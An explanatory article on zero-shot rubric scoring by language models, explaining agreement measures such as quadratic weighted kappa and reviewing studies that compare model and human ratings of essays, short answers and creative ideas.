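# How well language models apply a written rubric without scored examples

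## What zero-shot rating is and how it is checked against human raters

A rubric is a written scoring standard. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, examination boards use them to keep many markers consistent, and researchers use them to rate things that have no single right answer, such as short stories or business ideas. Since about 2023, many of them have also asked large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of text how to continue the text they receive, to score work with a rubric. Zero-shot rating means that the request contains only instructions, the rubric and the text to score, with no scored examples, and that nobody has trained the model on the task. A model used this way is a model rater, though many researchers call it an "LLM judge" or "autorater".

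### The rubric

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) follows the education literature in defining a rubric as a coherent set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance on them. A criterion is one quality the rater judges, such as organisation. A level description states what a text must be like to earn a given score on that criterion. A bare scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) has no level descriptions, so it is not strictly a rubric, although some researchers call it one.

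Here is a small invented rubric for an essay on whether school should start an hour later.

| Score | Organisation | Use of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Clear plan throughout; each paragraph leads to the next | Specific, relevant support for every claim |
| 4 | Clear plan with one or two abrupt turns | Specific support for most claims |
| 3 | Visible plan, but some paragraphs out of place | Support for some claims, often general |
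| 2 | Related sentences together, but no overall plan | Little support, or support beside the point |
| 1 | No visible order | No support |

In analytic scoring, the rater gives a separate score for each column, so an essay with good structure and thin support might get a 5 and a 2. In holistic scoring, the rater gives the whole essay one score, usually the level whose description fits best overall. The rater can't tell from the table whether the same essay should then get a 3 or a 4. Rubrics also differ in how general they are. This one would work for almost any argumentative essay, whereas a task-specific rubric might list the reasons about sleep or bus timetables that a good answer should contain.

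### What the model receives and returns

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, print a complete set of scoring materials for a sixth-grade writing test in the United States. Their zero-shot prompt, the text sent to the model, opens with a one-sentence instruction to score the student's response from 0 to 4 using the item and the rubric. It then gives the story the students read, about a small boy who gets stuck between a washing machine and a dryer while a slightly older child is babysitting. After the story are the assignment, which is to retell the episode from another character's point of view, and a holistic rubric. The rubric has eight or nine descriptions at each level from 1 to 4 and a list of reasons for a 0, such as a blank, copied or off-topic answer. The model receives all this with one student's response.

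The model's output depends on what the user requests, and can be a single digit. In a more elaborate version of the prompt, Xiong and colleagues asked for a short structured record with the features observed in the story, the reason they fit one level, and a whole number from 0 to 4. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero.

The nearest alternative is prompting with anchor examples, which are sample texts shown with their correct scores to illustrate what a level means. For this version, Xiong and colleagues added five student stories, one at each score from 0 to 4, each with a score on which two human raters had agreed. The story that earned a 0 is mostly copied from the source, and the one that earned a 1 is a flat summary of the plot. Such examples provide information that the level descriptions lack. In this rubric, a 4 requires the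 student to use dialogue, description and pacing "effectively", while a 3 requires only that the student use them. Seeing a story at each of these two levels gives a rater some idea of where the line falls, which a rater with only the rubric's wording would have to guess.

Trained scoring software relies much more heavily on human scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how a mix of software and people scored about 9.7 million written answers. For each criterion on each essay question, the software combined two statistical models, one fitted to predict the first human rater's score and the other to predict the second's. Both used measures of grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning. Engineers refitted the models during the testing season to reflect how raters were scoring that spring. The rubric influences such a system almost entirely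 through the scores of the people who applied it, whereas a zero-shot rater is given the full text of the rubric and no scores.

### Two ways of reading off a score

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that a model is scoring an essay with the invented rubric and, at the point where the number belongs, puts a probability of 0.2 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. The simple method takes the number that the model writes, which at zero temperature is the likeliest one, 4. The other method averages the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

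0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed this probability-weighted score in *G-Eval* for rating summaries and dialogue. They saw two problems with the simple method. One digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the written scores hardly vary. Models also mostly write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many texts tied. Two essays that both receive a written 4 might have weighted averages of 4.1 and 3.7, a difference that may be useful.

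GPT-4's score probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the frequencies instead. Four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s, for example, would again average 4.1. Providers that do release probabilities may give only the top few. The procedure in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) works from at most five alternatives per token. It finds the token that holds the score, discards alternatives that are not valid scores, assigns zero probability to any score missing from the list, and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

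The average generally seems to be the better choice. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared it with the single most likely judgment across several models and formats and found it more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. But their task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, where breaking ties earns credit, so the finding applies only loosely to matching a human score on a rubric. They also found that the advantage shrinks when the model writes out its reasoning before judging, which concentrates the probability on one number. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, writing out reasoning beforehand reduced the distribution's standard deviation from about 10% of the scale's length to about 4%.

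Averaging will not correct a model that scores too harshly, because its whole distribution of scores is too low. Some measures of agreement also need whole numbers, so the researcher has to round an average such as 4.1 to 4.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare a model's score with a human reference score, which can be one rater's score, the average of several raters' scores, or the result of a procedure. In Texas, for example, the reference score for an essay criterion is the sum of two raters' scores. If those differ by more than a point, it is twice an expert's score instead.

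Three imaginary models rate ten essays whose human reference scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The harsh model gives every essay one point less than the humans did. The jumbled model has the right average but mixes up some essays with neighbouring scores. Its scores, in the same order, are 3, 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5, 4, 4 and 5. The constant model gives every essay a 3.

| Measure | Harsh model | Jumbled model | Constant model |
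| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | undefined |
| QWK | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Offset | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Exact agreement is the share of texts on which the model and the human reference give the same score. It is simple but easy to misread, because it treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by four, and because much of the agreement on a short scale can occur by chance. The constant model, which gives every text a 3, has higher exact agreement than the harsh model. Adjacent agreement, which also counts scores one point apart, is an even looser measure.

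Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation, the usual version, is 1 whenever one set is a straight-line function of the other with a positive slope, so adding a constant to every score in one set doesn't change it. Spearman's and Kendall's versions use only the order in which the scores rank the texts. Because correlation can be high even when the scores themselves are far apart, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) put QWK ahead of it in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, a synthesis of 65 studies.

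QWK, short for quadratic weighted kappa, is the standard measure in automated essay scoring. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here O_ij is the number of texts that humans scored i and the model scored j. E_ij is the number expected if the model kept the same overall distribution of scores but assigned them to texts at random. The weight w_ij is the penalty for a disagreement, equal to the square of the difference between i and j. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the example of an essay that humans rated 6, for which a model score of 5 is a minor disagreement and a score of 1 is a severe one. With squared differences, the penalty for the 1 is 25 times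 the penalty for the 5. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

The harsh model's scores all differ from the human scores by one point, so the average observed penalty is 1. The chance figure is the average squared gap when each of the ten human scores is paired with each of the ten model scores, regardless of essay. Over those hundred pairs it is 3.1, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68.

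A second formula makes it easier to see where the lost 0.32 went. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a close approximation to QWK:

$$\kappa \approx r \times \frac{2\,\sigma_H\,\sigma_M}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2 + (\mu_H - \mu_M)^2}$$

where r is the correlation, the μ's are the average human and model scores, and the σ's are their standard deviations. Both sets of scores in the example have a variance of 1.05, and their averages differ by 1, so the result is 1 × 2.1/3.1, again 0.68. The fraction can never exceed 1, so QWK cannot exceed a positive correlation. It falls short when the model's average is off, and also when the model's scores are bunched more tightly or spread more widely than the human ones. A model with perfect correlation and the right average but half the human spread would get 0.8. This matters in practice because, as Huynh and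 colleagues point out, model raters often compress or shift the scale relative to people. They chose Kendall's measure for their own comparisons to get around it.

QWK depends on the essays as well as on the rater. If half of the essays had human scores of 3 and half had 4, the harsh model would make the same one-point errors, but its QWK would drop to 0.33 because those errors would be larger relative to the variation in scores. QWK values from different sets of essays are therefore only roughly comparable.

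Krippendorff's alpha, like QWK, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the scores pooled, while QWK uses each rater's own distribution of scores. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between scores (the table uses squared differences).

Finally, the offset is the average amount by which the model scores above or below the human reference. It is the crudest of these measures but often the most useful alongside a correlation. A correlation of 1 and an offset of −1 describe the harsh model completely. The 0.68 alone is not enough, because a model with no offset that puts many essays in the wrong order could get the same value.

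### How much agreement is enough

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena write in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* that most researchers judge a scoring system by how closely it agrees with human scores. But people disagree with each other, so perfect agreement, a score of 1, is not a sensible target. The usual standard is the agreement between two human raters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives the common justification that nobody can reasonably expect an automated scorer to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves.

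Agreement between human raters varies widely across datasets. In the state test that Xiong and colleagues used, pairs of trained raters reached a QWK between 0.94 and 0.96. In ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by learners of English with scores on six criteria, Uto puts the average QWK between two raters at 0.50. A model with a QWK of 0.65 would therefore be well below human agreement on the state test but above it on ELLIPSE.

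Uto explains that a model can agree with the average of two raters more closely than the raters agree with each other without being superhuman, because averaging reduces the raters' random error. Suppose that each rater's score is a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that the whole population of raters would give. If two raters correlate at 0.5, half of the variance in a single rater's scores is error. Averaging the two raters halves the error variance, so true differences make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, of the variance in the average. A model that always produced the true score would then correlate with that average at the square root of two thirds, about 0.82. Uto estimates the same ceiling for ELLIPSE, where human raters correlate with each other at 0.50. A model with as much random error as one human rater would reach 0.58, so a model that slightly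 exceeds human-to-human agreement may be only as good as one more rater. The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, and Uto notes that the real ceiling may be lower where raters err in the same direction.

Testing programmes also use fixed thresholds. Many come from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012, which *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) summarises. The QWK between software and humans should be at least 0.70, on the reasoning that the software then accounts for about half of the variance in human scores (0.7 squared is 0.49). It should also be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between humans, and the offset should be no more than 0.15 of a standard deviation. Texas applies the first and third rules to summed essay scores, and uses the second where it has a human-to-human QWK for comparison.

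The jumbled model passes the first rule, at 0.71, and the harsh model fails it, at 0.68. For many purposes that seems backwards, because the harsh model put every essay in the right order and adding a point to each score would make it perfect, while no such correction exists for the jumbled model. The offset rule does show what is wrong with the harsh model, whose scores are off by nearly a full standard deviation, more than six times the limit. But somebody has to score some essays by hand to learn that the correction is one point, and much of the appeal of zero-shot rating was not needing human scores.

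### Following the rubric and matching its users

All of these measures compare the model's scores with human raters' scores, and none of them includes the rubric. A high value is therefore evidence that the model reproduces how particular raters applied the rubric, but only indirect evidence that it applied the rubric's text. A model can match the raters without following the rubric, or follow it and still disagree with them.

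Suppose that everyone marking the school-hours essays takes a point off for bad spelling, although the invented rubric has no criterion for it. This is a rating convention, a practice that human raters share but the rubric does not state. A model that ignores spelling will disagree with these raters because it followed the rubric. Conversely, a model that rewarded length could agree with human raters quite well, because long essays tend to contain more evidence, even though the rubric does not mention length. Xiong and colleagues were concerned enough about this to state in their longer prompts that length is not a criterion. Reducing rater error does not remove the problem. Uto's true score, which the ideal model has to predict, is the average over a population of raters, so it includes the effect of any convention that the whole population shares.

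The rubric's text is often too vague to settle a score, as when it refers to "most claims" without saying how many that is. Human raters learn an answer in training and may have other materials to consult. The sixth-grade rubric refers its users to a separate chart of language skills by grade, but the prompt does not include the chart, and the longer prompts tell the model not to guess what is in it. If the model and the human raters then differ over how many grammatical errors are too many for a twelve-year-old, it is hard to call that a failure to follow the rubric.

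Agreement among several models does not show that they agree with human raters either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes and found that clarifying the rubric increased agreement among models but not agreement with humans. Models may share a reading of the rubric that its human users do not, or a habit unrelated to the rubric.

Testing whether a model follows the rubric's text requires changing either the rubric or the essay. A researcher can rescore the same essay after changing the rubric, for instance by deleting the evidence column or swapping two level descriptions, and see whether the scores change accordingly. The researcher can also keep the rubric fixed and change something in the essay that no criterion covers, which should leave the scores the same. Neither experiment needs human scores, but checking whether the model agrees with the people who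 use the rubric does. Whether following the rubric or agreeing with human raters matters more depends on the purpose. A school replacing one of its two markers needs agreement, while a researcher who wrote a new rubric to get away from the old markers' habits may not want it.

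## Agreement with human raters on student writing

Studies comparing language models with human essay raters vary widely in the agreement they report. Li and colleagues found 65 such studies from January 2022 to August 2025. They recorded quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97, mostly above 0.30. For another 22, they recorded correlations from 0.05 to 0.91, many of them between 0.50 and 0.80. They did not calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results too inconsistently to combine.

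### Why the published figures vary so much

Some of the spread comes from what researchers choose to report. A study that tries several models, prompts and criteria can produce dozens of agreement figures. Some researchers publish the full range, while others publish an average or only the best figure. One study in the synthesis had QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59 for different combinations of model, prompt and essay set. Publishing only the top figure would have given readers a very different impression. Li and colleagues suggest that computer scientists, who are often trying to improve a system, are more likely than researchers in language or education to report the best case.

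The reported agreement also depends on the measure, so a model like the harsh one in the previous section could enter the synthesis with either a high correlation or a mediocre QWK. The writers ranged from primary school pupils to postgraduates and wrote in seven languages, although 53 of the 65 studies used English essays. Most tasks tested writing itself, while seven studies used essays that also tested knowledge of a subject such as physics. The human scores varied in quality, so a low QWK could result from poor scoring by the model or by the human raters.

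The synthesis by Li and colleagues combines results from zero-shot rating with results from other methods. They planned to record whether each study had trained its model on scored essays or refined its prompts, but gave up because the papers were so often unclear. Some of the highest agreement values may therefore come from models trained on many human scores.

The synthesis also mostly covers two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 appears in 32 of the studies, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five, and Gemini in three. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, but comparing two old models can't show whether agreement kept rising with later ones.

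### Ranking the essays and getting the level right

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, because every model scores the same essays with the same rubric. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six models without training on the task, because the researchers believe most educators will use models that way. For each essay, the model received the essay question, rubric, score range and student's text, and returned a score and a short explanation.

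The essays came from two public collections. ASAP, from a 2012 competition, contains essays by American school students. Its Task 1 has 1,783 essays, each with an overall score from 1 to 6. Its Task 7 has 1,569 shorter essays, with scores for ideas, organisation, style and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation) and a total from 0 to 12. DREsS contains essays by undergraduates learning English, and Mathew and colleagues used 1,917 of them. Its scores for content, organisation and language add up to a total from 3 to 15. Two people scored each ASAP essay, so the models' agreement with human raters can be compared with the raters' agreement with each other. This is not possible for DREsS, which has only one set of scores per essay.

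In the table, each cell gives the QWK and then the correlation with the first human rater.

| Rater | ASAP Task 1 | ASAP Task 7 | DREsS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human rater | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 | none |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.17 / 0.40 | 0.12 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 / 0.57 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.19 / 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
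| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.15 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.36 |

No model agrees with the first human rater nearly as closely as the second human rater does. But the correlations on the ASAP essays are much higher than the QWK values, often by a factor of two or more, so the models rank the essays better than QWK alone would indicate. In Uto's approximation, QWK is the correlation times a fraction that falls when the model's scores differ from the rater's in average or spread. For Llama 3 on Task 1, the QWK is 0.30 and the correlation is 0.57, so the fraction is about 0.53 and these differences remove nearly half of the possible agreement. On this task's six-point scale, Llama 3's scores differed from the first rater's by an average of 1.25 points, GPT-3.5's by 2.8 points, and the second human rater's by about a third of a point.

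Using a sample of human scores to correct the level and spread of the model's scores would raise Llama 3's QWK to 0.57 at most. That is still well short of 0.72, so part of the disagreement comes from how Llama 3 ranks the essays.

Sometimes, though, a model's scores are at about the right level. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, Aydın, Kışla and colleagues gave GPT-4o 590 texts by adult learners of Turkish, who had 20 minutes to write an e-mail complaining about a tour. The prompt contained no scored examples, only a rubric based on the Common European Framework of Reference, a widely used description of language levels. The rubric has six criteria (task completion, coherence, grammar, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, and format) and gives a total from 0 to 10. GPT-4o's totals had a QWK of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.73 with those of the human raters. The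 two figures are close because, without any correction, the model's scores had nearly the same average as the raters' (6.2 against 6.1) and a similar standard deviation (2.2 against 2.4).

GPT-4o's result does not show that it is a much better rater than the six models in the table, because much else differed too. The Turkish writers ranged from beginners to advanced learners, which makes their texts easier to rank correctly than school essays by students of similar age. A few of the texts were random keystrokes or in another language, and the raters and GPT-4o all gave these a zero, which improves both measures slightly.

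The 0.72 also can't be compared with agreement between human raters, because each text received a score from only one of the 20 raters. The raters had an average of nine and a half years of scoring experience, but they evidently differed in strictness. About a third of the variation in the gap between GPT-4o's score and the human score was associated with which rater had scored the text. The average gap was only 0.09 points, but in 15% of cases the two scores were more than 2.5 points apart.

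### Which essays the models score too high or too low

Mathew and colleagues grouped the essays by human score and averaged the gap between model and human scores in each group. In general, the models scored weak essays higher than the human raters did and strong essays lower, and the gap changed roughly linearly in between. But on Task 7 the models scored somewhat low across almost the whole range, and Llama 2 scored most of the DREsS essays too high.

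Mathew and colleagues are probably right to conclude that the models avoid the ends of the scale, but the trend is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any imperfect rater would produce it. Suppose that two human raters have the same average and the same spread, and that their scores correlate at 0.72. If the first rater puts a group of essays two points above the average, the second will on average put them only 1.44 points above it, because some of the first rater's high scores were too high by chance. The second rater will therefore seem to avoid high scores, and low ones for the same reason. A model with the same spread as the human raters but a correlation of 0.5 would show the pattern even more strongly. The distributions of the scores are better evidence. On Task 7, most of the models put a large share of the essays near the middle of the scale, while GPT-3.5 put them near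 the bottom.

To explain the gaps, Mathew and colleagues read essays that the models and raters scored very differently. The weak essays that the models overrated were usually readable but short, with little support for their claims. The models tended to give them credit for addressing the question. Every essay that the raters gave the top score contained errors that a grammar checker could find, mostly in spelling. These errors often appeared in the models' explanations, and the models gave those essays a lower score.

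When models take off marks for spelling slips that human raters forgive in an otherwise excellent essay, the models may be following the rubric more closely, since conventions are one of the four criteria on Task 7. The raters may be following a customary rating practice instead. It is also possible that the models give spelling too much weight. Mathew and colleagues lean towards the view that the models take a more literal approach, but they acknowledge that no existing set of essays allows a proper test of whether people are more tolerant of small errors when the content is good.

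The Turkish texts show a similar pattern. When GPT-4o scored a text at least four points lower than the rater did, the text had often not fulfilled the task. GPT-4o tended to give such a text a zero, while the raters gave partial credit. GPT-4o also seemed harsher than the raters on wrong word endings and vocabulary when a reader could still work out the meaning.

Some of the large gaps in the other direction are easier to explain, because the raters had given low scores to texts with suspiciously polished passages, which they thought came from the internet. None of the rubric's six criteria concerns copying, so GPT-4o scored only the writing, while the raters also judged whether the student had written it. When Aydın and colleagues removed every text with a gap of four points or more, the QWK rose to 0.76, although removing the worst disagreements will improve almost any agreement figure.

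Mathew and colleagues also checked whether the models' explanations matched their scores. They used a separate program to count the praise and criticism of each quality in the rubric. Essays with more praise generally had higher scores, and those with more criticism had lower ones. They then fitted a statistical model to predict scores from these counts. On Task 7, praise for ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's scores, while criticism of conventions and style best predicted GPT-3.5's. The two models therefore seem to have weighted the criteria quite differently, despite having the same rubric. This evidence is indirect, since a model's score may not result from the comments it writes. A model's comments can also be consistent with its scores even when those scores agree poorly with people's, as the table shows.

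### Agreement on single criteria

A model and human raters can agree much less on individual criteria than on the total score. In the Turkish study, GPT-4o's total correlated with the raters' total at 0.73, but the correlations for single criteria were all lower, ranging from 0.65 for task completion down to 0.44 for format.

GPT-4o's score on one criterion often correlated as strongly with the raters' score on a different criterion as with their score on the same one. Its coherence score correlated at 0.61 with the raters' coherence score and at 0.64 with their task completion score. Its format score correlated more strongly with the raters' coherence score (0.51) than with their format score (0.44). If GPT-4o and the raters had judged six separate qualities in the same way, each GPT-4o score should have correlated best with the raters' score on the same criterion. Much of the agreement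 on the total seems to come from a shared impression of how good the text is overall. The raters did not separate the criteria very sharply either, since their scores for task completion and coherence correlated at 0.82.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used much narrower criteria. It covered 631 short answers in German, which university students wrote after searching the web. Each answer responded to one of eight tasks, four in economics and four in medicine. One economics task asked for arguments for and against personalised nudges to save energy, and one medical task concerned a toddler's ear infection. Most of the criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reached a clear conclusion or named the most likely diagnosis. The two with longer scales were coherence (0 to 3) and the number of arguments (0 to 4). The models scored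 95 criteria across the eight tasks, which together with a total for each task made 103 comparisons.

Two to five trained raters had scored each answer, and they did not agree very well. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.57 and 0.75 for the totals. For single criteria it ranged from about zero to 1, and was 0.04, for example, for whether an answer on nudges had reached a conclusion. Only 37 of the 103 comparisons reached the level that Baumartz and colleagues considered at least tentatively acceptable, and five of these were in economics.

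Because there was no agreed correct score, Baumartz and colleagues tested whether a model could take a rater's place. They replaced one person's scores with a model's and recalculated alpha for the group. For 91 of the 103 comparisons, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha. They also tested whether a model matches the rest of the group about as well as a human member does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. At least one combination passed this second test for 90 of the 103 comparisons.

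These results are less impressive than they sound. Baumartz and colleagues describe them as best-case results. They replaced each rater in turn with 15 models, using various prompts, for a total of 20,464 attempts, or about 200 per comparison. Only 14.6% of the attempts left alpha the same or higher. With 200 attempts on a set of at most 122 answers, some will succeed by luck. Others succeed because the replaced rater disagreed with the others. Where the raters hardly agree, a model can replace one of them without lowering agreement and still rate poorly.

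Replacing two raters with models worked for 93 of the 103 comparisons, slightly more than replacing one. This is less impressive than it seems, because models tend to agree with each other more than people do. In a group of two models and one person, alpha can rise even if neither model agrees with the person more than the replaced raters did.

The result also comes only partly from zero-shot prompting. The simplest prompt was zero-shot and contained the task, the criteria and the permitted scores. Other prompts added a transcript of the raters' training meeting, a few scored examples, or measurements of the text such as its readability. The simple prompt did about as well as the elaborate ones for two of the models, but Llama 3.3, which most often performed best, did better with longer prompts. The "ensemble" in the paper's title means picking the best model and prompt for each criterion,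 not pooling the models' scores. Picking them requires human scores for comparison.

Content criteria seem harder for models to apply when they require judging whether the student is right. Keith, Pavlik and colleagues, in *Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts*, tested four models against human coders on college essays about four theories of crime. Of the criteria in the coding scheme, the models made the fewest errors on whether the student had listed a concept that belongs to the theory and the most on whether the student had defined it correctly. They also did better on theories that can be stated briefly than on complex ones. Results differed little across the study's five types of prompt.

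### Short answers

Short answers are only a few sentences long, and the rubric usually states fairly exactly what earns a point, so they might seem easier to score than essays. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) collected 890 QWK values from eight studies that all used the same ten questions. These come from another public ASAP collection, in which American school students answered questions on science or on a passage they had read. The typical answer is about 25 to 60 words long.

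Of the 890 values in Hardy's inventory, 400 come from models trained on scored answers and 490 from models that only received a prompt. In the four studies that used trained models alone, the median QWK was between 0.69 and 0.76. In the two that used prompting alone, it was 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for a mixture of six models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some of the prompts contained scored examples, so the prompting results are not strictly zero-shot, and Hardy does not estimate zero-shot performance separately. Hardy notes that the best result from prompting GPT-4 was well below the baseline that older scoring software set in 2012.

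Hardy puts much of the blame on how GPT-style models work. Such models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, whereas encoder models such as BERT learn to use the text on both sides of a gap. According to the abstract, GPT-style models fall short of encoders by 0.37 on average. That number needs some care. Hardy analysed the QWK values on a transformed scale,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

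and the 0.37 is a difference in z converted back as if it were a QWK itself. Starting from a QWK of 0.75, the estimated difference leads to about 0.53, which is a drop of 0.22. Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the estimates in any case.

A bigger problem with the explanation is that much of the gap could come from scored answers, which the encoders had been given and most of the GPT-style models had not. All 320 encoder results come from trained models, while 490 of the 570 GPT-style results come from prompting. The analysis accounts for differences between training methods, but it includes no prompted encoders to compare with.

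Hardy found that human agreement on a question did not predict how well the models would do on it. The clearest case is a question that asks students to name one trait of Rose, a character in a story, and support it with a detail. The rubric awards one point for each. Human raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.97, their highest on any of the ten questions. Agreement with human raters was 0.50 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for the best of the trained systems.

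When Hardy tried several models on the question, they often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "caring for her sister", which describe what Rose feels or does in one scene. The raters did not count these as character traits. It's debatable whether the models failed to follow the rubric, which does not define "trait". The word can loosely mean any feature of a person, but the raters readily agreed on the narrower meaning. Hardy reports informally that giving the models more detailed instructions on this point, and the full story, made little difference.

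Agreement was lower on questions about reading passages than on science questions across the whole collection. This fits the results of Keith and colleagues reasonably well. Checking whether an answer mentions something is easier for the models than judging whether that thing is correct or relevant.

Selective reporting is a problem for short answers too. Hardy found 75 studies that tested language models on this collection, and excluded 65 because they did not report QWK or did not cover all ten questions. Hardy suspects that many of the researchers left out the questions on which their models did badly. If so, the published results as a whole show better performance than the 890 values do.

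### Whether newer models do better

Comparing studies can't resolve this question. Baumartz and colleagues mention experiments by Yoshida in which four models from 2024, most of them small and cheap, reached a QWK of around 0.6 on essays from the TOEFL English test. That is higher than the QWK of any model in the table above, including GPT-5 mini, but the essays and the rubric were different.

Newer models did not consistently agree with human raters better than older ones on the same essays. GPT-5 mini had a lower correlation with the raters than GPT-4.1 on all three of Mathew and colleagues' essay sets, although its average error was slightly smaller on the two ASAP tasks. Llama 4 did worse than Llama 3 on the ASAP essays and better on DREsS. Mathew and colleagues conclude that general progress in language models does not necessarily bring closer agreement with essay raters. But GPT-5 mini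 is the small version of its generation, so it differs from GPT-4.1 in size as well as age.

Model size seems to matter somewhat. Among the models that Baumartz and colleagues tested, parameter count correlated at 0.23 with the agreement of the resulting group, and Hardy also found a small advantage for larger models. In the essays on theories of crime, where all four models had the same material and coding scheme, Claude Sonnet 4 did best and GPT-4.1 Mini did worst. The choice of model made more difference there than the wording of the prompt.

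None of these studies used a frontier model from 2026 to score student writing. Baumartz and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 only to improve the wording of a prompt, because data protection rules required the students' answers to stay on local computers. The low figures for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models. The ASAP essays and their human scores have been public since 2012, so a new model tested on them may have seen both in training, and high agreement would then partly reflect memorization.

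## Agreement with human raters on creativity tests, everyday ideas and stories

The essay rubrics named the qualities to judge, but much creativity research uses no rubric. Its standard method is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Several experts in a field rate each product independently, and the researcher averages their scores if they agree well enough. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) explain in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* that the experts normally receive no specific scoring criteria and rely on their own understanding of the field. The justification is that no measure of a work's creativity is better than the collective judgment of experts.

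The technique therefore leaves the meaning of creativity almost entirely to the raters. The researcher chooses the experts and the scale, and takes agreement among the experts as evidence that they have the same thing in mind. If they all give credit for practicality, it becomes part of the reference score even though no one wrote it down. The whole scoring standard is a rating convention, so a model has no text to follow unless the researcher writes a rubric that tries to put the experts' shared understanding into words. The model then has to guess whatever the rubric leaves out.

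Many researchers train their raters or give them definitions, so studies differ a good deal in how much of the raters' standard is written down.

### What models take "creative" to mean

When nobody defines "creativity", the result depends on how the model interprets the word. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this interpretation in six models, most of them small or cheap versions of their makers' models: GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 3.5-8K, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models rated how important each of 26 standards is to a product being creative, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to earlier research, people use these standards when judging creativity. They include rarity, surprise, artistry, feasibility and brand name.

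Lyu and colleagues report that the models on average treated 17 of the 26 standards as important. Seventeen standards have an average above the midpoint of 4, but only 11 count as important under their own rule, which requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 4. Either way, standards related to novelty had the highest averages, with "paradigm shift" at 6.77 and "breakthrough" at 6.59. Feasibility averaged 3.35, fashionability 2.61 and brand name 1.70. The number of standards treated as important varied by model, with 20 each for GPT-4.1 mini and Grok, 14 each for DeepSeek and ERNIE, 12 for Claude and 11 for Gemini.

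Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the factors a model lists as important may not be the ones that affect its scores, so they also had the models rate ideas. They asked 293 people for solutions to two business problems and for ways to save water, and got 1,103 usable ideas. Three trained raters and the six models scored each idea from 1 (completely not creative) to 7 (completely creative). The paper's main text gives these labels but doesn't define creativity.

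The correlation with the average human score was 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.49 for Grok, 0.46 for DeepSeek and ERNIE, and 0.41 for Claude and Gemini. Averaging the six models' scores gave a correlation of 0.50, slightly below the best model's. Averaging should have helped much more if the models' errors had been independent, so the models probably make many of the same errors.

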